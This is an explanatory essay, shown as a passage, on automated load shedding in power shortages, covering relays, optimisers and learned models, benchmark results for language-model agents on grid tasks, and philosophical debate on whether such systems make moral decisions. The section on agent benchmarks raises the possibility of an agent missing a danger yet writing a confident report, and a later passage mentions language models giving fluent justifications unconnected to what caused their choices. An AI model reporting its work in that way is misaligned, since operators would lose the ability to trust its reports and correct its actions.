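# Do automated utility-maximising control systems make moral decisions, and what oversight do they need?

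## How power is cut automatically in a shortage

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some electricity users to rebalance supply and demand on a power grid. Grid companies do this when a large power station fails, a storm takes down lines, or demand on a very cold or hot day exceeds what generators can produce. People on the disconnected lines lose light and heating, and some lose the use of medical equipment, while everyone else keeps their supply. Often a control system picks the district to disconnect, using settings that people chose months or years earlier. A control system is equipment or software that measures a process and acts on it without waiting for a person.

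A system that cuts power automatically in a shortage distributes harm, which raises the questions of whether it makes a moral decision and who must approve, supervise and answer for it. The answers depend largely on how the system makes the cuts. A switch with one stored number and a program that weighs thousands of households against each other are both automatic, but they leave people very different decisions to make.

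### Balance and frequency

An alternating-current grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators must feed in at every moment what users draw at that moment. The first cushion is the rotation of the turbines and generators themselves. When users draw more than the turbines deliver, the missing energy comes out of that rotation, the machines slow down, and the frequency of the current falls with them from its normal value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). Falling frequency therefore signals a shortage, and the speed of the fall indicates its size. Aghajan, Jimenez Aparicio and colleagues, in *Adaptive Under-Frequency Load Shedding in Power Systems with Socio-Technical Criticality Functions*, use the standard relation, which comes from what engineers call the swing equation:

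ΔP = Σ (2HᵢSᵢ / fₙ) × (dfᵢ/dt)

Here ΔP is supply minus demand, and the sum runs over all the generators. Sᵢ is a generator's rated capacity, fₙ the normal frequency, and dfᵢ/dt the rate of change of frequency at that generator. Hᵢ, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the generator could deliver its rated output from the energy of its rotation alone. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 10,000 megawatts (MW) of generators running, each with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and supply suddenly falls 1,000 MW short of demand. Frequency starts dropping at 0.75 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would fall below 59 hertz in under a second and a half.

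If nobody disconnects anything during a shortage, the result is worse than a general dimming. When the grid's frequency falls too low, power stations automatically disconnect to protect their turbines from running too slowly. Each disconnection deepens the shortage for the rest of the grid. Power also shifts to the remaining lines and can overload them. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Machine Learning for Scalable and Optimal Load Shedding Under Power System Contingency*, put the time before such cascading failures begin at seconds to a few minutes. A full cascade blacks out the whole region, including hospitals, and engineers may need days to restore power. The case for cutting off some users is therefore strong, but choosing which ones is hard.

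### A relay with a fixed threshold

According to Aghajan and colleagues, the most widely used automatic scheme works in stages. Utilities fit under-frequency relays to some of their feeders. A feeder is a local power line serving one area, and is usually the smallest unit that load shedding switches off. An under-frequency relay is a switch that disconnects the feeder automatically when frequency falls below a set value. One group of relays might trip at 59.3 hertz, another at 59.0, and others at lower values, so a more severe disturbance disconnects more feeders.

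People make every choice beforehand. Engineers at the grid operator set the number of stages, the thresholds and the share of demand to cut at each stage, within the limits of reliability standards, and the local utility picks which feeders to disconnect. In an emergency, the relay acts in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to step in. Operators can only change the settings before the event or reconnect people after it.

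Because the scheme uses a single set of thresholds for every emergency, it may cut too much load or too little. It also doesn't account for where the problem is. Zhou and Zhu point out that cutting load at the same fixed rate everywhere does not specifically help a badly overloaded line. Adaptive versions improve on the fixed scheme by measuring how fast frequency is falling as well as how far it has fallen. They use the swing equation to estimate the shortage, cut load equal to a preset percentage of it, then measure again. None of these schemes has to return frequency fully to normal, because slower controls take over after a few dozen seconds.

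### A priority list with rotation

Grid operators can foresee some shortages, such as when supply will fall short for a whole evening. They then have minutes, sometimes hours, to arrange the cuts. The operator tells each utility how many megawatts to drop, and the utility's staff, or software they supervise, disconnect feeders in the order set by a list. After a set time they reconnect those feeders and cut the next ones. The list excludes critical loads, meaning users such as hospitals whose supply the utility protects. The Texas cuts of February 2021 were meant to rotate in this way.

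In rotating outages, the utility, usually with regulators and local authorities, decides in advance which customers count as critical, in what order the others lose power and how long each outage lasts. The process takes minutes, and a person can intervene at any step, for example by skipping a feeder, shortening an outage or responding to a phone call from a care home. Rotation spreads the same total shortage over more people.

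A priority list can also drive an automatic scheme. Aghajan and colleagues give each block of load a "criticality" value between 0 and 1. Their software disconnects blocks in order, starting with the least critical, until the total covers the shortage; on a small grid it can look the answer up in a table prepared beforehand. They tested this on a simulated version of Quebec's grid, with 20 blocks each in Montreal and Quebec City and six different generator failures. The scheme shed about as much load in total as simpler rules did, but in several cases frequency fell slightly further. When one large generating unit failed, frequency reached a low of 57.72 hertz, against 57.85 when both cities shed equal amounts. In another case the priority scheme did slightly better than the alternatives. The contestable judgements are made when the criticality functions are built, well before any emergency.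 The researchers note that this work might take input from local authorities, utilities and system operators, along with data on how outages affect people of different ages and incomes.

### An optimiser

A list ranks feeders one at a time. It can't compare two small feeders with one large one, or allow for the fact that a cut in one place relieves an overloaded line while the same cut elsewhere does not. An optimiser can. It is a program that searches the permitted options for the one with the best value of an objective function, the formula that the system makes as large or as small as it can. A bare version for load shedding looks like this:

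Minimise: Σ wᵢsᵢ

Subject to:

- Σ sᵢ ≥ D
- 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ Lᵢ − Kᵢ for every feeder i
- |Fₗ(s)| ≤ Fₗᵐᵃˣ for every line l

The program chooses sᵢ, the megawatts to cut on feeder i. The weight wᵢ expresses how bad it is to cut one megawatt there, and the objective adds these up. The three conditions underneath are constraints, which the choice must satisfy whatever the objective function comes to. The cuts must cover the shortage D. No feeder may lose more than its load Lᵢ minus the critical part Kᵢ. And the power flowing on each line after the cuts, Fₗ(s), must stay within what the line can carry. (Where the equipment can only switch whole feeders, sᵢ must be either zero or the full load.)

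The program can therefore protect a hospital with either a very large weight or a constraint. With a very large weight, it cuts the hospital's power only when every alternative scores worse, but this can happen if enough small losses elsewhere add up. A constraint prevents the cut however large the losses elsewhere are. In a bad enough emergency, however, no option may satisfy every constraint, and the program then has no solution to return. Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that very extreme failures can leave their own formulation without a solution, and suggest letting the program disconnect other parts of the network as well.

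Their formulation adds voltage limits and the equations of alternating-current flow to the one above, and it lets the program use spare generating capacity before it cuts anyone's power. The cost of cutting power at each location rises with the square of the amount cut, at a rate that engineers can vary with the priority of the users there. When costs rise in a straight line, as in the version above, the program puts as much of the cut as it can on the users with the lowest weight. With squared costs, each further megawatt cut in the same place adds more to the total than the last, so the cuts tend to spread out. An engineer might choose either formula for mathematical convenience, but the choice also determines how concentrated the harm will be.

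The people who write the program's objective, weights and constraints decide nearly everything in advance, though they don't know which feeders it will choose to cut. It is harder to say how fast the system can act. Standard software can solve the problem for grids of practical size, but the control centre first has to collect measurements from the whole system and then send out orders, and storms that cause shortages also break communications. An operator can review and refuse the proposed cuts if the shortage allows a few minutes and the utility hasn't wired the program straight to the switches.

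### A learned model that imitates the optimiser

To get the optimiser's answers at close to a relay's speed, engineers can solve the problem many times beforehand and train a model on the results. Zhou and Zhu run the optimiser offline over a range of demand levels and line failures, then use the solutions to train a neural network for each load centre (a node of the grid where users draw power). Each network uses only local inputs, namely demand, voltage, frequency, and the flows on adjacent lines before and after the failure. Its output is the marginal cost αᵢ, which measures how much the cost for the whole grid would change with a little more or less power at that point. Once a location's spare generating capacity has run out, its total contribution is (αᵢ − bᵢ) / 2aᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ come from the cost curve. The software limits this result to the permitted range and cuts users' power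 by the amount that exceeds the spare capacity.

The load centre can respond almost at once because it needs no message from the control centre. The tests were simulations on a standard 118-node network and an artificial 2,000-node model of Texas. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) uses the same method of solving first and learning afterwards, with an objective that accounts for fairness.

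Engineers still choose the weights and constraints, and now also the emergencies that go into the training set. If the utility later changes its priorities, someone has to solve the cases again and retrain the network. The method relies on each failure leaving a distinct pattern in the local measurements, so a network cannot distinguish two failures that look alike from its location. A person has no more chance to intervene during the event than with a relay. An inspector can read a relay's threshold off a settings sheet, but cannot tell from the numbers inside a neural network whom it will cut. The inspector has to test the network on cases, which may be poorly chosen.

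### What AI does in control rooms now

Most of the AI in grid operation is used for forecasting. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (August 2025) describes two working tools, one that predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold and another that predicts the demand of large flexible users. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead. A third tool, to catch errors behind odd market prices, was still in development. None of the current uses listed disconnects customers, though large language models might be used in an emergency to assess the state of the system and recommend load shedding to operators. ERCOT's reasons for going slowly include scattered and incomplete data, few staff trained in machine learning, security rules that restrict cloud computing,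 and the difficulty of explaining a model's output to engineers who must rely on it.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, report that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults, and predict supply and demand. They propose that the amount of automation depend on the consequences of an error. Software that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, while automatic protection of the grid may need a fallback and a manual mode.

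Language-model agents are at an earlier stage. In these programs, a language model plans a task, calls other software and acts on the results. In June 2026, Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, judged work on such agents in power engineering to be almost entirely experimental. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. One award went to a university team for a scenario-planning tool that is still at the research stage, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). The design closest to load shedding, described in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), does the reverse job of reconnecting users after an outage.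 Language models propose plans from a list of feasible actions, and a conventional power-flow calculation checks each plan before it is carried out.

### How language-model agents score on grid tasks

Whether the model did the physics itself explains the apparent contradiction in these results. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium open models the standard problem of setting generators to minimise cost within the grid's limits, without a solver to call. The models satisfied about 55–60% of the constraints, but that figure overstates how well they did. One model kept every generator within its limits and nearly every voltage in range, yet got the power balance right at only 7.5% of locations on a 14-node grid.

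Language models do better with proper tools. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) had them call an established solver for the same kind of problem, and every model they tried succeeded on a 118-node test grid. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose a design rule that no number should reach the operator unless a trusted solver produced it and it passed a check. Even with tools, their agent for diagnosing equipment failures repaired only 17 of 39 cases, though it reduced total violations of the grid's limits by 52.3%.

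The best agents do very well on short, well-defined tasks. Trashchenkov wrote 41 such tasks, including one on switching and load shedding, and scored the answers by recomputing the engineering quantities. An agent running GPT-5.5 gave workable answers to 40 of the 41 published tasks and to all 41 new variants. Cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, depending partly on the software around them, and one of the errors was a fault current a thousand times too small. In one case all three main agents disagreed with the scoring program, and the program was wrong. The networks in these tasks have only a few nodes.

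Agents did less well when they had to search a larger space for danger. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, asked agents to find the 20 worst double failures among 1,035 possible pairs on a 39-node grid, using at most 80 detailed checks. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, though its results varied widely between runs. A simple script that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%. The agents also had a tool for adjusting generators to reduce the danger, but none of the language models used it. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four agents handled three planning tasks well overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the quickest to finish, missed a critical failure.

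These scores come from particular models at particular dates, and newer models may well do better. They suggest that weakness on textbook-sized problems isn't keeping agents out of the control room. A likelier reason for caution is that an agent could miss a danger on a large grid and still write a confident report, which would give the operator no hint of the danger.

### A worked example

The following example and its figures are invented. A town has four feeders, each carrying 10 MW. The grid operator needs the town to use 10 MW less for four hours.

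| Feeder | Load | Households | Outage cost per MWh | Expected deaths per hour off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 10 MW | 2,000 | $9,000 | 0.002 |
| Flats | 10 MW | 5,000 | $3,000 | 0.006 |
| Offices | 10 MW | 3,000 | $15,000 | 0.001 |
| Hospital | 10 MW | 1,000 | $40,000 | 0.050 |

The outage cost, which engineers call the value of lost load, is an estimate, in money, of what users lose for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they don't receive. An expected 0.002 deaths per hour means one death, on average, in every 500 hours without power on that feeder.

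Switching off any one feeder meets the requirement exactly. The utility can leave a single feeder off for the whole period or rotate, so a plan consists of the hours off for each of the four feeders, which can't be negative and must add up to four. Every such plan withholds the same 40 MWh. The utility still has to choose an objective function. It could set its optimiser to minimise money lost, expected deaths, the number of households affected or some mixture of these, and it could add a constraint that keeps Hospital on throughout. Four hours also leave time for someone to review the plan before the switches open, which is never possible with an under-frequency relay.

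## Whether a control system decides, and when a decision is moral

An optimiser set to minimise expected deaths in the four-feeder town would switch off Offices for the whole four hours, resulting in 0.004 expected deaths. If it were set to minimise money lost, it would switch off Flats. Either way, a resident might well say that the computer decided who lost power. Whether that is literally true depends on what deciding involves, and even if the computer did decide, its decision may not have been a moral one.

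### Two senses of deciding

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, deciding is selecting a course of action, however the selection comes about, as when a person picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out which actions are available, evaluating them, and choosing based on that evaluation.

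A sceptic can accept that computers decide in the narrow sense, since a coin can settle a matter too, but deny that they decide in the broad sense. Moor answered with A. L. Samuel's checkers program. An exhaustive search of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, so the program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it could reach. The score is a polynomial whose weighted terms each represent a feature of the board. Over many games, some against itself, the program changed the weights and tried new terms until it could beat a champion. It surveys the options, evaluates them and picks one, which Moor considered a paradigm of decision making. He thought a program could decide by formula, because a patient human who chose moves with the same formula would still be deciding. He also thought awareness was unnecessary, since people make complicated decisions in heavy traffic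 while thinking about something else.

The load-shedding optimiser resembles Samuel's program quite closely, as its objective Σ wᵢsᵢ is also a weighted sum. But Samuel's program could correct its weights because wins and losses showed which ones worked. A power cut doesn't show whether a megawatt-hour on Flats deserved a lower weight than one on Hill. People have to set those weights, which gives the sceptic a better argument.

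### The objection that the designers decided

On this argument, the machine only carries out a decision that its designers already made:

1. The designers choose the objective function, the weights, the constraints and the search method.
2. Given those choices, the measurements from the grid determine which feeders the program cuts.
3. Whoever chooses everything that determines an outcome, apart from the facts of the situation, has decided on that outcome.
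4. So the designers decided which feeders to cut, and the program merely worked out and executed their decision.

The first two premises are true of an ordinary optimiser, leaving aside exact ties. Premise 3 is the doubtful one.

Moor discussed a similar argument, that humans make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. He replied that people who argue this confuse the power to decide with the ability to decide. Having the power means being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them. Voters confer that power, and in a sense they use the president to make decisions, yet the president still decides. Likewise, a utility can give a program the power to choose feeders, and the program may still make the choice.

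This refutes the idea that a tool can't decide because somebody uses it. It doesn't fully answer premise 3, because voters don't write the president's objective function. A closer comparison is a clerk told to disconnect whichever feeders have the lowest total on a given table. With four feeders, whoever wrote the instructions can easily see what the clerk will do. But if ten of forty equal feeders must go off, there are about 848 million combinations, and which of them keep every line within its limits depends on readings that nobody has until the day. The person who wrote the instructions decided that the combination with the lowest total should be disconnected, but had no opinion about whether a particular street should lose power on a particular evening.

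Deciding on a rule therefore isn't the same as deciding each case under it. Legislators who pass a tax formula haven't decided that a certain shopkeeper owes $4,112. But it would be odd to say that the tax office's computer decided it either, since the amount was calculated. A defender of the objection could still argue that nobody decides which feeders to switch off, because the answer follows from the rule and the readings.

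The retreat is reasonable for a tax bill, where there are no alternatives to choose between. It is less convincing for a program that generates rival plans, compares them and rejects all but one, because those activities make up deciding in the broad sense. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, added that a chess program can play championship chess even if its moves are fully causally determined. If so, determinism shouldn't disqualify the optimiser from deciding either. The most defensible conclusion is that people decide what counts as a loss and how much weight each loss gets, and the program decides which feeders to cut.

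### What each system leaves open

How large the machine's part is depends on how much remains open until the moment of action.

An under-frequency relay does not compare alternative plans. Whether and when it acts depends only on whether and when the grid's frequency drops to the threshold. At most, the relay selects an action in the narrow sense, and even that overstates what it does, since a fuse does as much.

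Software that follows a priority list has slightly more to do, because the size of the shortage determines how far down the list the cuts go, but the ranking is already set. In Moor's example, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. A utility would mislead residents in much the same way if it said "the system" had selected their district when a committee had already ranked the feeders.

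The optimiser chooses the feeders, so it decides in the broad sense as clearly as the checkers program does. But a person has already chosen whether it counts money or deaths. In the worked example, that choice moves the outage from Flats to Offices, so the person made the more consequential decision.

The learned model is the hardest case. Its network sets the size of the cut without listing or comparing plans, because the optimiser already did the comparing on the training cases. On Moor's account, the learned model therefore decides less than the optimiser it imitates, even when both cut the same load. But the engineers have also decided less in advance. Müller (2020) explains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that with machine learning, the programmer doesn't really know which patterns in the data the system has used. If a line fails in a way that resembles nothing in the training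 set, the network still returns a number, although no engineer considered that case and no optimiser solved it. Thousands of people could lose power through a choice that no human or machine weighed. For anyone supervising the grid, that seems worse than having a machine that plainly decides.

It is at least useful to say that the optimiser "decides", though some readers will suspect that the word is only a figure of speech. Moor's 2007 article uses a rough test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Treating the relay this way adds nothing to "it trips at 59.3 hertz". For the optimiser, "it will cut whatever costs least on its figures" is a far better guide than tracing the code.

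It may also make vendors and deployers seem less responsible. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a research agenda on ethics in software engineering, proposes an experiment with short written scenarios to test whether wording such as "the agent decided" has this effect. A utility reporting on an outage can avoid the problem by stating both which feeders the program picked and who set the weights.

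### Three conditions for a moral decision

People who say a machine makes moral decisions may mean that its decisions affect someone's serious interests, that it responds to moral reasons when deciding, or that someone can properly ask it to justify its decisions. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The optimiser clearly affects serious interests when it cuts off people's power, but so does the relay. This test is easy to meet. According to *Artificial moral agents*, even a robot vacuum cleaner arguably faces a moral challenge when a ladybird is in its path. A decision's effects are a good reason to examine how it was made, but we can't infer anything from them about what made it.

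Whether the optimiser responds to moral reasons depends on what responding requires, which is disputed. On an undemanding view, a system responds to a reason if the relevant fact changes what it does in the right direction. For example, if new data raise the expected deaths on Offices from 0.001 to 0.007 per hour, the optimiser that minimises deaths switches off Hill instead. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, wrote that an autonomous system can minimise harm only if it is cognizant of possible harmful consequences and selects its actions accordingly. The optimiser meets this condition if having figures for those consequences is enough to be cognizant of them.

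On a more demanding view, a decision is moral only if the system responds to deaths as something that matters morally. If an engineer relabelled the column "expected deaths per hour" as "expected spoiled cheeses per hour" without changing the figures, the program would run exactly as before and cut the same feeder. The people who chose the column supplied the knowledge that deaths matter more than cheese.

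Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. In their view, a machine that uses a table of numbers for possible outcomes to calculate the action with the highest utility isn't reasoning about ethics, because even a calculator could be said to maximise the utility of correct arithmetic. A person who tries to apply utilitarian principles but always gets the sums wrong might still be a utilitarian.

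Moor would ask why ethics should require more than chess does. A chess program has no consciousness, and it plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. But the rules of chess define winning, so the program only has to process the information well. In load shedding, much of the moral work is deciding what counts as doing well, and people do that before the program runs. An optimiser could therefore perform its own task very well without doing any of that moral work.

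Moor drew a similar distinction about justification, between decisions under clear standards and decisions under fuzzy ones. Someone who regularly picks winning horses needs no justification, because the record is enough. A professor's grades have no such record, so anyone judging them has to look at the reasons. Load shedding involves both kinds of standard. There are clear standards for whether frequency recovers and whether a line stays within its limit. Whether Flats should have lost power before Hill is a fuzzy matter that a record of past outages can't settle.

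Moor believed that computers could meet this demand, and pointed to MYCIN, a medical program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It held more than 200 rules drawn from experts' criteria and could explain how it used them to reach a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. An optimiser can similarly report the total for the chosen plan, the total for the runner-up, and the constraint that ruled out a cheaper one. But if a resident of Flats asks why a lost megawatt-hour there counts for $3,000 when one on Offices counts for $15,000, the program can only return the figures. The resident needs a person to question about why those figures were chosen, which is the contestable part.

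A language model attached to the optimiser might produce a fluent defence of the $3,000. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give a reason not to put much weight on such a defence. Several ethical theories can recommend the same action for different reasons, so the reasons a machine offers need not be the ones that produced its behaviour. A machine with a good enough "rationalisation engine" could justify nearly anything it did. The bare optimiser's calculation, by contrast, is what caused its choice, and an auditor can run it again. Even so, being answerable involves more than supplying an explanation, and Moor himself held computers causally but not morally or legally responsible for their decisions.

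### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Three decades after his first article on the subject, Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, set out a scale on which to place such systems:

- Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine has to give out the right amount, and often limits daily withdrawals.
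- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents also have features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor thought of explicit ethical agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to it, and in 2009 he considered sophisticated ones futuristic. One of his examples was a system that would distribute aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and at some point have to choose whom to help first.

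The relay is an ethical impact agent. A scheme that never fits relays to the hospital's feeder is an implicit ethical agent, and so is an optimiser with a constraint that keeps Hospital on. An optimiser that also computes expected harm on every feeder is harder to classify. Like Moor's disaster-relief system, it shares a scarce resource among people who all need it. It also applies one general principle to situations that its designers never listed, but it doesn't interpret that principle. When saving money conflicts with preventing deaths, it resolves the conflict only by applying an exchange rate that somebody entered.

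Later writers use Moor's terms and would classify the optimiser differently. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, defines explicit ethical agents as those that use ethical knowledge or reasoning when deciding. An optimiser whose objective function includes expected deaths arguably meets that definition. *Immune Moral Models?* (2021) classifies every agent that engineers design from a pre-specified moral theory as implicit, because an explicit agent must have enough autonomy to choose an unethical action. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) bases the distinction on whether the system considers right and wrong as part of deciding. This returns to the earlier dispute, since it is unclear whether searching for the lowest number of deaths counts as considering what is right.

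Dyrkolbotn and colleagues tried to make the line precise. They wanted a test that an outside observer could apply, because the internal logic of modern systems is often too opaque to inspect. Explicit ethical agency, on their account, requires two things. The theory that best predicts the machine's behaviour must mark out some of its options as ethical, and nobody must be able to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those. Part of their formal version reads:

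(A \ G) \ C ≠ ∅

A is the set of available actions, G is the set of actions that are actually permitted, and C is the set of actions that would be evidence of a malfunction. The formula requires at least one available action that is wrong but would not be evidence of a malfunction. In the worked example, A contains the four feeders. If people expect the system to minimise deaths, G contains only Offices. If the optimiser returned Hospital or any other feeder except Offices, the engineers would look for a bug. Every wrong action would therefore be evidence of a malfunction, so the optimiser is only an implicit ethical agent.

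Under this test, the learned model seems to count as an explicit ethical agent, while the accurate program it was copying does not. The model seems to meet both requirements because engineers can't guarantee what a neural network will do in an unfamiliar emergency, yet the best theory of its behaviour is still that it cuts where the weighted harm is lowest. It differs from the program only in making mistakes nobody can foresee, which shouldn't count in its favour. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat unpredictability as evidence of autonomy but don't define autonomy, so a fuller definition might exclude the model.

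Moor had already conceded in 2007 that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might merely act as if it had general principles. If so, the optimiser is near the border between the two, and it matters little which side it is on. Nobody in this debate classes it as a full ethical agent. Wandmacher (2016) goes furthest, arguing against Moor in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that the "weaker" kinds are not agents at all. That argument depends on what moral agency requires.

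### The charge of ethical blindness

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) called the autonomous software of their day "ethically blind", meaning that its decision-making involved no explicit moral reasoning. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of their examples was the US blackout of 2003, when control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene.

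Wallach's *The Conscience Of The Machine* distinguishes two degrees of machine morality. A system has operational morality to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet and design its behaviour accordingly. The moral significance of what it does then lies entirely with the people who design and use it. Once designers can no longer predict how the system will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, which means it must process a range of moral considerations itself when it selects an action. Yale Scientific describes the two scales behind this distinction as autonomy, or what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, or which inputs it can use to decide. A thermostat, for example, is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace.

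A relay responds to frequency as a thermostat responds to temperature, and "blind" describes it exactly, because it would trip in the same way whether its feeder served a car park or a dialysis clinic. The word fits the optimiser less well. Its designers can't list every emergency in advance, which is when Wallach thinks a machine needs functional morality, and its calculation includes figures for harm. The optimiser is blind only in the sense that it can't question whether those figures are the right ones.

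The second kind of blindness has practical effects. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach names power grids among the most likely sources of computer-caused harm to many people, and observes that a real utilitarian calculation would require extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. The optimiser doesn't need that knowledge because someone has condensed it into a few columns. If a care home opened on Flats last month and nobody has revised the 0.006, the program will cut Flats as readily as before. An operator who lives in the town might know about the care home.

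The remedy need not be to build more moral reasoning into the machine. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises Wallach and Allen for including independence from human oversight in their definition of an artificial moral agent, because this draws attention away from solutions that need no autonomy. Lifts, for example, are a kind of robot train, but they pose no dilemmas about whom to run over because they travel in enclosed shafts. The equivalent on a grid is to give the hospital its own feeder and leave it out of the scheme. When a shortage allows hours rather than seconds for a response, a person can also review the plan, so speed is no longer a reason to leave the decision to the machine.

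### Prototypes with ethics scores and learned values

Stomberg and Tröschel (2024) have nevertheless put ethics explicitly into energy software, with the aim of what they call explicit moral agency. In *Enabling Moral Agency in Distributed Energy Management*, they extended WINZENT, a system in which software agents negotiate to coordinate a power network, so that every agent could include an ethics score, representing goodness and fairness, in its decisions. They found the approach feasible in a case study of a future city grid modelled on Bremerhaven in Germany, and they report that it didn't reduce the overall efficiency or effectiveness of the control.

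A score of this sort can certainly change who loses power. Suppose the town's utility adds one to its money-minimising optimiser, so that the program now minimises

money lost + λ × expected deaths

where λ is the number of dollars that one expected death counts for. Over four hours, cutting Flats costs $120,000 and 0.024 expected deaths, cutting Hill $360,000 and 0.008, and cutting Offices $600,000 and 0.004. If λ is below $15 million, the program still cuts Flats. Between $15 million and $60 million it cuts Hill, and above $60 million it cuts Offices. (Hospital never comes out best.)

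The score doesn't change how the program works, since it still minimises a weighted sum, now a slightly longer one. Calling one of the terms ethical gives no new reason to think that the optimiser responds to moral reasons, and people who already thought it did, because it took account of harm, didn't need the label. By the standard in *Immune Moral Models?*, an agent with a score that its designers took from a chosen moral theory remains implicit, whatever they intended. The advantage of the score is that λ is written down, so a regulator or a resident can see the number and argue about it. That is much harder when a judgement about lives is contained in a setting that engineers regard as technical. *(No) Separation of Concerns* uses the term "ethical fading" for people's failure to recognise the moral aspects of a situation, and warns that software agents may likewise make value-laden decisions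 without flagging them.

Systems that learn values raise a harder question, because no one writes down their behaviour. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) tests learning agents on a simulated neighbourhood grid. Each agent receives eleven numbers describing the current state, eight shared with the other agents and three private, such as its own battery charge. It then outputs six numbers that set how much energy to consume, store, give away, buy or sell. A reward measures how well the action respected one or more ethical considerations, and over time the agent learns to choose actions that earn higher rewards.

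*Chapter 3 Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, from a doctoral thesis that uses a simulator of this kind, explains how the rewards are produced. Each agent represents a household, an office building or a school, and four rules define what is moral. An action is moral if it improves the comfort of the agent's own building, makes comfort more equal across the neighbourhood, or avoids trading with the national grid. It is immoral if it costs the building's occupants too much money. A separate judging program for each of these values assesses every action, and together the programs produce the reward. The agents share energy day by day and don't shed load, but a building that consumes too much can leave another short of energy.

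*Immune Moral Models?* defines agents that learn what is ethical from experience or supervision as explicit ethical agents. This has some merit because an agent can learn behaviour that nobody programmed. If a school's agent learns to hold back on a winter evening so that households can heat their rooms, it has found that behaviour for itself. But it did so by pursuing rewards that people designed, and it would have learned to hoard if they had rewarded hoarding. The thesis holds that the guidance a system needs must come from humans, and calls the process "ethical injection".

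The thesis proposes that users should at first help the agents settle conflicts between the four values. A separate process identifies these dilemmas, asks users what they prefer in that context, and learns from their answers, so the agents need to ask less and less often. Eventually an agent settles conflicts between comfort, cost and fairness without consulting anybody, based on its users' earlier answers. This is a respectable way to act on a person's behalf in matters that mainly concern that person, but in a shortage the person who goes without may be a neighbour rather than the user who answered the questions.

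## Whether a control system can be a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Most adults are moral agents. Toddlers aren't, although they do many things on purpose, and neither are hurricanes, although they can kill many people. If the town's optimiser were a moral agent, the residents of Flats could blame it for their four hours in the dark much as they would blame a person.

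### What moral agency usually requires

Some philosophers emphasise that moral agents have duties, others that they deserve praise and blame. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, treats the first four conditions below as necessary capacities, and they are supposed to make the fifth possible:

- Action: the being does things intentionally. On the standard theory, this means that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does in the right way.
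- Moral concepts: it can use ideas such as wrongness, pain and equality accurately, and can tell a moral rule from a mere convention.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons: it notices morally relevant facts, counts them for or against an action, and would act differently if they were different.
- Moral understanding: it grasps why an action is wrong and can apply the explanation to a new case.
- Fitness to be held responsible: other people can properly praise or blame it and expect it to answer for what it did.

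A person can respond to moral considerations without understanding them. For example, an operator following a rulebook that puts hospitals first may assign the right weights and act on them without knowing why hospitals come first.

### Floridi and Sanders: agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) drop most of these conditions. They start from a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to record. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without a stimulus) and adaptable (experience can change the rules by which its state changes).

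An agent is then a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. To judge it, people set a threshold on the recorded quantities. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the town sets the threshold at 0.01 expected deaths per shortage. A system that cuts Flats for four hours, which causes 0.024 expected deaths, would count as evil, and one that cuts Offices, which causes 0.004, would count as good.

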